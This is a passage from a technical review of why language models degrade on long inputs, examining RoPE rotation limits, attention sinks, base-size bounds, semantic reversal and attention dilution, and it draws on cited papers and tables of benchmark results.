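The unscaled Yi-6B result is the biggest problem for this explanation. At 128k its positions run to eight times the trained range, and it still scores 9.0. With s = 16 the positions end at 8k, only twice the trained range, but the score is 4.1. If going further into unseen angles did more damage, the unscaled model would have the lower score. In these PI experiments, leaving the trained range seems to be necessary for collapse, but how far the positions go beyond it does not predict how bad the result is.

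Fine-tuning on positions beyond 4k may explain why the unscaled model and the s = 2 model tolerate inputs four times their covered length. It doesn't explain why the unscaled model is so much better than the s = 2 model at 128k, where the input is eight times that length for both.

Wei and colleagues suggest that Yi-6B is more sensitive to losing information from the fast pairs, which PI slows down. This could explain the slightly lower scores with large s on short excerpts. It doesn't explain the collapse well, because PI slows the fast pairs by the same factor at every input length, and the model with s = 16 worked at 64k. YaRN also collapsed at 128k, even though it leaves the 13 fastest pairs unchanged.

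Unseen rotations don't seem to fully explain Qwen1.5-7B's results either. With s = 2, fine-tuning on 32k sequences instead of 16k raised its score at 128k from 7.4 to 12.3. Dividing positions by 2 puts the end of the longer sequences at about 16k, well within the 32k that the model had presumably seen before. The additional training introduced no new angles, yet it removed most of the collapse. The 32k runs also lasted longer, so the model may simply have needed more training with the rescaled encoding.

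These questions remain open because *CNNSum* does not state the base of Qwen1.5-7B or measure attention in either model. Testing the explanation properly would require measuring how much the incomplete pairs contribute to the attention scores at 64k and 128k, with and without rescaling.

### Long distances that are too rare in training

A model can also learn little about a distance because it seldom occurs in training, as An and colleagues argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). This is plausible because a sequence of L tokens has only L − D pairs that are D places apart. A 4,096-token sequence has 4,095 pairs at distance 1 but only 96 at distance 4,000. Only a quarter of all token pairs are more than half the sequence apart, and 1% are more than nine tenths apart.

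Useful long-distance examples are even rarer in real training data, because developers often fill a long sequence with several short documents, and tokens in unrelated documents have no useful connection. LongRoPE2 (Shang et al.) relies on similar reasoning when it stretches some slow pairs by more than s.

If rarity is the problem, the usable range should end before the training length. RULER offers some support, since Llama 3.1 70B lost much of its accuracy within its training length. But the 8B version lost far less, so rarity can't be the whole explanation unless the two models' training data differed a lot. Rarity also fits a gradual decline better than a collapse, because the number of examples shrinks steadily with distance until it reaches zero at the training length.

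The fine-tuning results in *CNNSum* count somewhat against the idea that collapse comes from unseen rotations. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Yi-6B on 16k-token sequences made from short excerpts. These sequences contained few meaningful connections over more than 4k tokens, yet training on them greatly improved the model even at 64k. Much of the improvement apparently came from exposure to distant tokens, whether or not those tokens were relevant to each other.

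### Damage to attention sinks

Unseen angles alone don't explain why a model would produce nonsense or fail to use a sentence only 100 tokens back, as Chen and colleagues observed in LLaMA 7B. Wertheimer and colleagues propose that the attention sink links unseen angles to these failures. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the input, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning.

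Models need something like an attention sink because the softmax weights always add up to 1. When an attention head has nothing useful to retrieve, its weight still has to go somewhere, and it does the least harm on a token with almost no content. When there is a relevant token, weight moves to it from the sink.

Wertheimer and colleagues examined the keys and queries of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B to see how the sink gets its weight. In each head, the keys form one tight cluster and the queries another, and the two clusters point in somewhat opposite directions, so the dot product of a typical query and key is negative. The sink's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. The sink therefore gets more weight than a typical key.

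RoPE gradually undoes this arrangement. It rotates each key and query by an amount that depends on position, which spreads the key and query clusters around the origin. Within the training length, the spread is limited, and the model has learned to place the clusters so that they stay apart. Beyond that length, the slowly rotating dimension pairs turn further than they did in training, and the clusters begin to overlap. Some keys then align with queries by accident and get high positive scores.

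A few such accidents are enough to disrupt a head. Suppose the sink scores 0 and 8,000 other tokens score −11 each, so the sink gets 88% of the weight. If rotation raises just 100 of those tokens to a score of 1, the sink's share drops below 1%, and the head mixes in content from 100 tokens unrelated to the query. The head would also mishandle nearby text, because the stray tokens would compete with nearby tokens for weight.

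The measurements on Llama 3 8B, which was trained on sequences of 8k tokens, fit this account. The sink's share of attention was stable up to 8k tokens, then fell sharply to near zero. Each query's highest dot product rose at the same time. Neither change appeared in scores computed from the same keys and queries without the rotation.

They also derived two conditions for a model to work beyond its training length. Some coordinates must keep the clusters apart at any distance, and the others must finish their smearing within the training length, so that longer inputs bring nothing new. To test this they pretrained 3B models on 4k sequences with different encodings and ran RULER:

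| Encoding | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE, base 500,000 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Small base, so that every pair completes a turn | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Fast rotations on half the coordinates, with sharpening | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

The small base removes unseen rotations and prevents the sudden failure, but the model is weak at 4k and keeps getting worse as inputs grow, much like the version of Llama 2 with a base of 500. Only the encoding that meets both conditions keeps working on long inputs, and it also needs sharpened attention to do so. Without the sharpening, it scored 22.0 at 16k, compared with 40.1 for YaRN applied to the ordinary model without retraining.

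This is good evidence that rotation beyond the trained range disrupts sinks. It is less direct evidence that losing sinks causes the bad output, because the new encoding changes much more than the sink. A cleaner test would restore the first token's attention weight in an otherwise unmodified model and see whether its answers recover. The trained models were also small, and the RULER comparison stops at four times the training length. For Yi-6B, the sink account predicts the same result as unseen rotations in general, so the unscaled model's 9.0 is equally hard for it to explain.

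### Does RoPE repeat after 62,800 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B?

Wang, Min and Zou (2026) make a different argument based on rotation in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 reading-comprehension questions on texts of varying length. The F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 0.556 to 0.302 as the texts grew from 40% to 50% of a 128k window, and they put the threshold at about 55,300 tokens. They argue that RoPE repeats after about 62,832 tokens, so the model confuses distant positions.

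The figure of 62,832 tokens comes from 2π · 10,000, which assumes a base of 10,000. But according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5's developers raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when they lengthened the training sequences from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. With that base and d = 128, the slowest pair has a wavelength of about 5.1 million tokens, so after 62,832 tokens it has turned only 4.5 degrees.

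The argument would fail even with a base of 10,000. The slowest pair would then complete a turn after about 54,400 tokens, but the other 63 pairs would be at different points in their own turns, so the combination of angles would still distinguish positions one such turn apart. The prediction is also inconsistent with the paper's formula, which multiplies the period by 0.4 to 0.5 to get the threshold. For a period of 62,832 tokens, the threshold would be 25,000 to 31,000. Wang and colleagues instead compare the period itself with their measurement, and attribute the remaining gap to dispersed attention or an information bottleneck without measuring either.

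The scaling law of Liu and colleagues is a better guide here because it describes the kind of change Qwen2.5 went through, from a base of 10,000 at 4k to a larger base. The critical base for training at 32k is about 192,000, and Qwen2.5's base of 1,000,000 is well above that. The predicted limit is therefore the same as for Llama 2, between 105,000 and 129,000 tokens, or about twice the length at which the F1 score dropped.

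The drop may still be real, but it doesn't appear in summarisation. In *CNNSum*, the score of the instruction-tuned version of the same model fell from 14.0 at 32k tokens to 12.7 at 64k and 9.6 at 128k, with no sudden fall around 55,000 tokens.

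## Does slowing the rotations erase distinctions the model needs?

A second explanation for long-context failures applies even when every rotation falls within the range seen in training. Attention has to rank relevant tokens above irrelevant ones wherever they occur, and it has to tell neighbouring positions apart to keep track of word order. RoPE's rotations provide the score's only information about position by changing a token's score with its distance, but this change can also upset the ranking. Slower rotations therefore keep the ranking more stable but make neighbouring positions harder to distinguish.

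### How large must the base be?

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, calculated how slow the rotations must be for relevant tokens to stay ahead. They model a relevant token as one whose key nearly equals the query, and an irrelevant token as one with a random key. They also assume that all coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. On average, the products of different coordinates then cancel, and each pair contributes only a cosine. The relevant token's average lead in the dot product at distance m is

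lead(m) = 2σ² · Σᵢ cos(mθᵢ)

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the sum is 64 for a head with 128 coordinates, which form 64 pairs. At long distances the cosines of the fast pairs are positive or negative roughly at random and largely cancel, so a relevant token's average advantage over a random one depends on the slow pairs that have hardly turned. If the sum falls below zero, a random token scores higher on average than a relevant one.

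The lower bound on the base is the smallest base that keeps the sum at or above zero at every distance up to the context length. It has no simple formula, so Men and colleagues searched for it numerically:

| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4k | 27,000 |
| 16k | 310,000 |
| 32k | 640,000 |
| 64k | 2.1 million |
| 128k | 7.8 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

The bound is not a hard limit. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000, well below the 27,000 that the bound requires for its pretraining length of 4k, yet its chat version scored 85.6% on RULER at that length. Men and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many layers can pass information further than a single layer's attention reaches, which loosens the bound.

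The derivation's assumption that a relevant token's key is nearly identical to the query is also crude. In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Men and colleagues (2024) checked it on three Llama models and found that tokens with similar internal vectors do tend to get higher attention scores. But they used passages of only 1,024 tokens, and a positive correlation is much weaker than near-identity.

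### Low perplexity without retrieval

To test the bound, Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32k sequences with bases from 10,000 to 1 trillion. Perplexity hardly differed between the bases, but retrieval accuracy dropped sharply for those below the bound of 640,000. In the retrieval test, Long-eval, the model reads many similar lines, each giving a number for a named entry, and has to report the number for one entry. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy.

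The gap between perplexity and retrieval was even clearer with a base of 500. After fine-tuning at 32k, the model had low perplexity up to 128k tokens but failed to retrieve information from texts of only 1k. With such a small base, the sum of cosines turns negative at short distances. Men and colleagues think the model therefore concentrates on nearby tokens, which is usually enough to predict the next word.

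Training on long sequences doesn't make up for a base that is too small. A 2B model pretrained with a base of 100 on 4,096-token sequences could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. Raising the base to 10,000 and fine-tuning at 32k extended this range, but it remained far below 32k. A base of 1 million extended it further.

The most informative experiment compares two ways of extending Llama 2 from 4k to 32k tokens, both designed to avoid unseen rotations. Method 1 uses a base of 5 million. Method 2 slows pairs 44 to 63 by a factor of 8 and slows the faster pairs as much as a base of about 206,000 would.

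| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-eval accuracy at 15k | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Long-eval accuracy at 30k | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Distances up to 15k with a negative sum | 0 | 97 |
| Distances up to 30k with a negative sum | 0 | 2,554 |

Method 2 was slightly better at 15k but failed completely at 30k. The bound predicts this failure, and unseen rotations can't explain it because both models were within their fine-tuning length. However, the evidence is limited to one model and one retrieval task, on which Method 1 also did poorly.

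### How distance reverses a preference

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) defines both kinds of failure exactly. The definition of semantic reversal uses one query and two keys, one relevant and one irrelevant, both at the same distance m from the query. D(m) is the relevant key's score minus the irrelevant key's, and D(0) is assumed to be positive. A semantic reversal occurs at every distance where D(m) is negative. The reversal probability is the share of distances within the context where this happens.

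Positional insensitivity means that moving a key by one token hardly changes its score S. The measure is

g(m) = |S(m+1) − S(m)| / U

where U is the overall strength of the rotary pairs for that query and key (the square root of the sum of their squared amplitudes). The head is insensitive at distance m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold ζ.

An invented head with only two pairs shows how the failures are connected. The fast pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slow pair by 0.00002. Suppose the relevant key's lead is

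D(m) = cos(m) + 2 · cos(0.00002m)

The slow pair contributes 2 at short distances, and the fast pair contributes between −1 and 1. The lead therefore can't become negative until the slow pair's contribution drops below 1, which happens at a distance of about 52,000 tokens.

| Distance in tokens | Contribution of the slow pair | Share of distances around this point with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0% |
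| 60,000 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 78,540 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | −0.45 | 65% |
| 110,000 | −1.18 | 100% |

At exactly 60,000 tokens, the relevant key leads by 0.44. At 60,001 the irrelevant key leads by 0.24, although neither key's content has changed.

Position interpolation with s = 16 would slow both pairs and postpone the first reversals to about 840,000 tokens. But the largest change the fast pair can produce between neighbouring positions would fall from 0.96 to 0.06. Slowing only the slow pair by a factor of 16 would postpone the reversals just as much and leave the fast pair's signal intact. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN do roughly this, but a real head also has many pairs of intermediate speed, for which postponing reversals conflicts with preserving the signal between neighbouring positions.

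### What the 2026 theories prove

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, conclude that as the context grows without limit, attention eventually favours a near position over a much farther one only about half the time. They also conclude that the probability that a key scoring higher than another at one position will score lower at a different position approaches 0.5. They prove that an attention score can stay the same when a token moves or when a different token replaces it. A larger base makes tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder.

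Two members of that team, Du and Peng, later qualified the result with Wu. The value of 0.5 depends on treating scores at different distances as normally distributed. A sum of a fixed number of cosines has a maximum, unlike a normal distribution, so a longer context alone can't make the approximation exact. Wu and colleagues therefore state the limit only conditionally. The limit also describes extremely long texts, in which even the slowest pair has turned many times. With a base of 500,000 and 128 coordinates, that pair needs about 2.6 million tokens to turn once.

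Their theory allows some pairs to matter far more than others, which is realistic. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a single slow pair accounted for 92% of the squared strength in a sample of 40,960 comparisons between keys. This pair turns by only 31 degrees over 32k tokens. Without rescaling, it would turn by 124 degrees over 128k, and if it fully favoured the relevant key at distance zero, it would stop favouring it at about 95,000 tokens. YaRN with s = 4 would reduce the turn at 128k to 31 degrees, so slowing the rotation protects the ranking for a pair like this.

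The argument starts with the pairs that turn many times over a context of M tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined contribution of these fast pairs averages close to zero, with a variance of about half their squared strength. The remaining pairs are steadier but change little from one token to the next, so a head that must distinguish neighbouring positions needs a minimum share of its strength in fast pairs. A larger share makes reversals more likely. As M grows, more pairs count as fast, leaving fewer steady ones to preserve the lead.

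This leads to a context-length limit. Choose a tolerated reversal probability δ and a required response ζ between neighbouring positions. Under certain conditions there is a length M_max beyond which the same comparison between two keys can't satisfy both. Either reversals occur at more than a share δ of the distances, or no shift by one token changes the lead by as much as ζ. The conditions are fairly restrictive:

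- RoPE rotates all coordinates at its standard speeds, θᵢ = b^(−2i/d). YaRN's uneven stretching is therefore outside the theorem.
- The query and keys are the same at every length.
- The lengths come from a finite set for which a normal distribution predicts the reversal probability within a stated error.
- The calculated minimum reversal probability is at most δ at the shortest length in the set and above δ at the longest.

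The theorem only rules lengths out, so lengths below M_max are not guaranteed to be safe. For a head with 128 coordinates, a base of 1 million and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the first excluded length at about 520 million tokens, for any ζ that the fastest pair could supply on its own. Wu and colleagues describe the bound as deliberately conservative. In their measurements, they replace the constant 2π with an empirical value of 0.06, an unproven change that would reduce the figure to about 5 million. The theorem shows that the two needs conflict in principle, but it doesn't place a limit near 64k or 128k tokens.

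### Which tasks suffer from which failure?

Wu and colleagues also built RoPE Profiler, a tool that measures both weaknesses in a trained model. It takes queries and keys that the model computed during an ordinary test, holds them fixed, and recalculates their scores at other distances without running the model again. The Positional Score is the average response g between neighbouring positions, and the Semantic Score is 1 minus the average reversal probability.

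They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 task settings, where a setting is a task at a particular length or difficulty. Because the two scores have different scales, they ranked the settings on each score and compared the ranks. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to semantic reversal, while retrieval tasks with several competing keys were relatively more prone to positional insensitivity. The rankings for the two models correlated moderately, at 0.66.

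Three exceptions are hard to reconcile with the theory. They ask for the item next to a given one in a list, which seems to require fine positional resolution. In Llama they ranked between 34th and 38th for susceptibility to reversal, but in Qwen they ranked first to third. Wu and colleagues explain that these tasks combine content matching with local order, so the result depends on how each model represents them.

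Errors on such tasks need not come from long contexts. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can locate a fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens but still fail to retrieve the last few items of a short list.

Wu and colleagues also used the diagnosis to choose a fix that requires no training. In the half of the settings most prone to reversal, they weakened the fast pairs in selected heads or stopped them from rotating. In the other half, they strengthened the fast pairs. Accuracy rose in 63% of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama, by up to 25 points.

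The team found these gains by trying several strengths of adjustment for each setting and reporting the most successful one, measured on the same examples used to select it. Some of the 49 settings would improve this way by chance. Thirty-three settings have only 25 examples each, so a gain of 20 points there means five more correct answers. Three have only 12, so a gain of 25 points means three more. The reported gains are also only for the adjustment that the diagnosis recommended, so they don't show whether the opposite adjustment would have done worse.

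The bigger problem in applying these results to collapse is that the stated input lengths run only from 500 to about 16k tokens, which both models handle normally. The results suggest that RoPE contributes to ordinary errors at these lengths, but they don't show what happens at 64k or 128k.

### From one attention head to a whole model

Each theorem concerns the attention scores of a single head, while a model combines the outputs of many heads across many layers. A model could avoid the conflict by using fast pairs in some heads to track word order and slow pairs in others to match content. Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires the same comparison to satisfy both needs.

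Some evidence suggests that training leads models to favour certain pairs. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025), Chiang and Yogatama suggest that models have trouble using coordinates that RoPE turns through a wide range of angles. In a controlled experiment, applying RoPE caused a model to make little use of some coordinates. The dominance of a single slow pair in Qwen3's first layer is consistent with their suggestion. Neglecting fast pairs would reduce the risk of reversals but waste part of each head.

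Du and colleagues, however, report from their experiments that having many heads and layers is not enough to overcome the limits. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a 2026 study of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, found that recall from long contexts depends on retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text. A failure in those heads could therefore damage the model's answers even if most other heads still worked. The study also found that rotation speed affects how well retrieval heads function but the base setting does not, so a bound on the base alone may leave out the relevant factor.

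Another limitation is that Wu and colleagues calculated scores at distances of up to 128k by moving stored queries and keys apart, without running the models on 128k tokens. In a real text of that length, earlier layers would have mixed in information from many more tokens, so the later queries and keys would be different.

### Sudden collapse or growing unreliability?

Both 2026 theories mainly predict that reversals become more common as slow pairs turn further, with no special change at the training length. The increase can still be steep for an individual head. In the two-pair example, reversals go from never happening to always happening as the distance doubles from about 52,000 to 105,000 tokens. Heads with different mixtures of pairs would reach this point at different distances, which should make the whole model's decline more gradual. But Method 2's drop from 0.40 to zero between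 15k and 30k suggests that a whole model can also fail quickly on a task that depends on ranking similar lines.

Tests on summarizing novels in *CNNSum* suggest that losing positional resolution does little harm by itself. On 16k excerpts, position interpolation with s = 16 lowered the scores of both fine-tuned models by less than two points. This drop fits the theory but is far smaller than a collapse.

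The bound on the base doesn't fully explain Yi-6B's results either. Its base of 5 million is above the requirement for 64k but below the 7.8 million required for 128k, which fits the unscaled model's weaker score at 128k. NTK-aware scaling raises the base to about 10 million with s = 2 and about 41 million with s = 8. Both exceed the requirement for 128k, so summaries at that length should have improved, but they got worse.

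Qwen2.5-7B's base of 1 million, by contrast, meets the bound for 32k but not for 64k, yet the instruction-tuned version's summaries got only slightly worse between those lengths. A base below the bound may well make retrieval less reliable, but in these two models the bound does not predict where summarisation collapses.

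## Does attention spread too thinly over long inputs?

Bringing the rotations back into their trained range only partly rescues a model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on 8k-token sequences and tested them on longer inputs with three RULER tasks. Single-fact retrieval asks for one planted item, multi-key retrieval adds decoys, and variable tracking requires the model to follow a chain of assignments. With ordinary RoPE and full attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones, the model scored 100%, 99% and 42% on these tasks at 8k. At 16k it scored zero on all three. The team then applied dynamic YaRN without retraining, which gave these scores:

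| Input length | Single fact | Multi-key | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 100% | 99% | 42% |
| 16k | 99% | 93% | 21% |
| 32k | 92% | 84% | 6% |
| 64k | 74% | 58% | 3% |
| 128k | 44% | 39% | 1% |

With YaRN, no pair reaches an unfamiliar angle at any of these lengths. The recovery at 16k is good evidence that unfamiliar angles caused the first collapse, but they can't explain why single-fact retrieval then falls from 99% to 44%. The slower rotations may have made some positions harder to distinguish. Another possible cause, unrelated to position, is that a longer input contains more tokens that compete for attention.

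### How many competitors can one token outweigh?

Suppose an input has n tokens and only one is relevant to the current query. Its score is higher than the others by Δ, and the others all score the same. Softmax then gives the relevant token

weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

The weight is one half when e^Δ equals n − 1, so the lead it needs is

Δ = ln(n − 1)

If all other tokens score equally, a relevant token's pre-softmax attention score must be about 9.0 higher than theirs to receive half of a head's attention at 8k tokens, and about 11.8 higher at 128k. If this lead stays at 9.0 as the input grows, the token's weight falls from 50% at 8k to 11% at 64k and 6% at 128k, and irrelevant tokens supply the rest of the head's output. This loss of weight is called attention dilution.

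Dilution is gradual, with no sudden change at the training length. Doubling the input can at most halve the token's attention weight. But accuracy can fall faster than the weight, because a model's answer changes as soon as a wrong token becomes more probable than the right one.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the weight of token j. The entropy H is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln n if all n tokens share it equally. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. For example, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, which is equivalent to 2.3 equally weighted tokens.

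### Sharpening attention as the input grows

The obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the input length, n. In the example, a lead of 9.0 has to become 11.8 at 128k, so the factor is 1.31, which is ln 131,072 divided by ln 8,192. Logarithmic scaling makes the factor proportional to ln n. The early Qwen models used such a factor beyond their training length. A later variant, scalable softmax, also learns a constant for each head.

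At s = 16, YaRN sharpens attention by multiplying scores by 1.63, which in this example would raise the relevant token's weight at 128k from 6% to 95%. Peng and colleagues fitted this rule to perplexity rather than deriving it from the number of competing tokens. They found the rule also worked fairly well for Llama 2 and took this as a sign that it might carry over to other models.

By this calculation, the YaRN model had more than enough sharpening at 128k, yet it found fewer than half of the planted facts. Either the competing tokens' scores were much closer to the relevant token's than the example assumes, or the stretched rotations caused part of the failure.

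### Collapse without unseen rotations

Hu and colleagues separated the two problems with HoPE, a position encoding that rotates only the fast pairs. In their version, every rotating pair has a wavelength of at most 4,096 tokens, so it completes at least two turns within the training length. The remaining coordinates don't rotate. A longer input therefore can't produce an unfamiliar angle, but the model with HoPE and full attention still fell from 75% on single-fact retrieval at 32k tokens to 1% at 64k.

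They then added logarithmic scaling at test time, without changing the model's weights. For a query at position p beyond 8,192, they multiplied the query vector by

1 + 0.1 · ln(p / 8,192)

This is YaRN's formula applied to the queries alone, so scores grow by only 1.28 at 128k. In each cell below, the first figure is the score without scaling and the second the score with it:

| Input length | Single fact | Multi-key | Variable tracking |
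|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 99% → 100% | 92% → 98% | 17% → 19% |
| 32k | 75% → 100% | 4% → 97% | 5% → 18% |
| 64k | 1% → 100% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 21% |
| 128k | 0% → 98% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 6% |

This is the clearest evidence that dilution can make a model collapse, because only the sharpness of attention changed between the two conditions. The weights, positions and test questions were the same.

The entropy measurements are consistent with this. The team used the last 16 tokens of 100 passages as queries and lengthened the input only by adding earlier text, so the queries and their nearest 8k tokens stayed the same at every length. Without scaling, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8k to 7.07 at 64k, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,180 tokens instead of about 85. Logarithmic scaling roughly halved the change in entropy.

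At 128k tokens, the HoPE model found 98% of single facts with weaker sharpening than the YaRN model, which found 44%. Too little sharpening is therefore unlikely to be the YaRN model's main problem, though the comparison isn't exact because the two models were trained separately with different encodings.

Even with sharpening, multi-key retrieval fell to 48% at 128k, and variable tracking, already at 54% at 8k, fell to 6%. The models are also far smaller than those in *CNNSum*, all three tasks are artificial, and the team had turned 5% of the training samples into tasks of this kind.

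The experiment provides limited evidence about broken summaries because of its scoring method. For each token of the answer, the model received the correct preceding tokens rather than its own output, so it could not get stuck in a loop or copy the input for pages. Hu and colleagues also did not test summarisation.

### How fast does sharpening have to grow?

Theorists have derived growth rates for the sharpening factor that range from the square root of ln n to a power of n, because they make different assumptions about how close other tokens' attention scores are to the highest score.

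Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, studied a simple case in which all tokens are equally similar to one another. Each token's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. They multiply these products by γ ln n. A token's own term in the softmax is then n^γ, and the other terms add up to about n^(1 + γρ). The two are equal at

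γ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, for example, the critical γ is 2, so the factor has to be about 18 at 8k and 24 at 128k. Below the critical value, all tokens get almost the same weight, and their outputs become more alike. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention no longer moves information between tokens. The result supports logarithmic scaling, but the model is highly simplified, with the same vectors used as queries, keys and values and no position encoding.

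With random scores, the factor can grow more slowly. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, analysed a network before training, when its scores are random because its weights are. The highest of n normally distributed scores rises roughly with the square root of ln n, so the leading token's advantage grows with the input even without the factor. The factor has to supply only the remaining increase, which also grows with the square root of ln n.

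In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) assumed instead that the keys are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. As more keys arrive, some of them land very close to the query and to one another. With a sharpening factor β, softmax gives similar weight to all keys whose scores are within about 1/β of the top. The number of such keys is proportional to

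n · β^(−(d−1)/2)

To keep this number constant, β has to grow as n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows more slowly, attention averages over more and more keys, and if it grows faster, the nearest key eventually gets all the weight.

The required factor depends heavily on the dimension. Going from 8k to 128k multiplies n by 16, which raises the factor by less than 5% when d = 128 but quadruples it if the keys vary in only five dimensions. The formula describes the limit of very long inputs, so these figures are only a rough guide at 128k. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the various growth rates reflect different arrangements of the competing scores and don't contradict each other.

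Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this idea into a general rule. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical sharpening is the largest value that

ln N(t) / t

takes at any gap t. For equal competitors that trail by Δ, this is ln n / Δ, which agrees with the calculation above.

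Under this rule, close competitors greatly increase the sharpening that a longer text needs. Suppose an 8k text contains eight decoys that trail the relevant token by only 2, and a 128k text contains 128 of them. The critical value rises from (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.1 to (ln 129)/2 ≈ 2.4. Sharpening therefore has to more than double, whereas distant competitors alone would require a factor of only 1.31. This may be why multi-key retrieval, with its decoys, declined so much more than single-fact retrieval under logarithmic scaling. A novel is probably more like the text with decoys, because the same characters and places recur throughout.

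Measurements on two models confirm that no single growth rate suits every model. Hayase and Karakida tested different sharpening rules on Qwen-7B-Chat, trained at 8k, using books and scientific papers. Perplexity was lowest when the sharpening factor grew roughly as (ln n)^2.5 at 16k and (ln n)² at 32k, both faster than Qwen's own ln n. In a small GPT model that learned its factors during training on 1,024-token sequences, they grew only as about (ln n)^0.4. The gap rule, using only the models' attention scores, correctly predicted growth faster than ln n for Qwen and slower for the GPT model. However, the Qwen results measure only perplexity and stop at 32k.

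*AdaRoPE* (2026) argues against applying one factor to the whole model, because attention heads differ in how much sharpening they need. The gap rule leads to the same conclusion. A head that matches an exact name has few close competitors, while a head that matches any mention of a journey may have thousands. A factor that suits the second head could make the first attend only to its top match.

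### Dilution when every position stays familiar

Another experiment removes long positions altogether. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document in its input that answers a question. They restarted the position count at the beginning of each document and placed the question at position 300, so adding documents never produced a larger position. They trained it on 256 documents at a time. For comparison, they trained a conventional retriever, which turns each document into a vector and compares each vector with the question separately, so documents don't compete in a softmax.

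| Documents | Approximate tokens | Language model | Conventional retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45,000 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 225,000 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 450,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 900,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The figures are the share of web search questions for which the right document ranked first. Both systems lose accuracy because a larger collection of documents contains more plausible wrong answers. At about 90,000 tokens they are equally accurate, so the harder task can account for the whole drop up to that point. The language model falls behind only at longer lengths, and its accuracy collapses near a million tokens.

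Attention had moved to the wrong documents. In the layer where the model's answer becomes fixed, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The output shrank by only 36%, so text from irrelevant documents had replaced text from the right one.

A version trained with logarithmic scaling reached about 17% at 10,000 documents, close to the conventional retriever, but the right document still got only about 2% of the attention weight in that layer. The ranking also got worse. At least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 98% of the questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. Sharpening can't fix a head that ranks the wrong document first, because it increases the lead of whichever token is already on top.

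The experiment shows that dilution alone can cause a collapse, but in this model it did so only at lengths well beyond 128k. The input also consisted of unrelated documents, unlike the chapters of a novel, which depend on one another.

### Low entropy doesn't mean the right tokens

Researchers have linked attention entropy to long-context failures since at least 2023. Zhang, Li and Liu (2024), in *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*, measured it in the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 128 documents. Entropy rose steadily with the number of tokens, as they had expected, only in the first two layers. In the later layers it hardly changed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They inferred that a model needs stable entropy in those layers to work properly, and proposed a logarithmic factor that leaves the first two layers and all positions within the pretraining length unchanged.

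Retrieval errors also tend to occur where attention entropy is high. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B with PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN on finding a sentence hidden at various depths in long documents. The models often failed at the lengths and depths where their attention was most spread out. Fine-tuning on 32k sequences instead of 4k ones, with the same total number of tokens, lowered entropy and greatly improved retrieval. But longer training sequences also change what a model learns about distant positions, so the lower entropy may not have caused the improvement.

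Hu and colleagues found that retrieval can fail even when entropy stays stable. They compared two sparse-attention models, NSA and HiLS, both using HoPE. In sparse attention, a selector picks a limited number of text blocks and the model attends only to those. Between 8k and 64k, entropy changed by only 0.31 for NSA and 0.20 for HiLS, compared with 2.64 for full attention. Yet NSA's single-fact retrieval fell from 89% at 8k to 25% at 32k and 9% at 128k, while HiLS scored 100% at all three lengths.

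The difference lies in which blocks the selectors prefer. For each planted fact, the team checked whether any layer ranked the block containing it first, or at least among the top eight:

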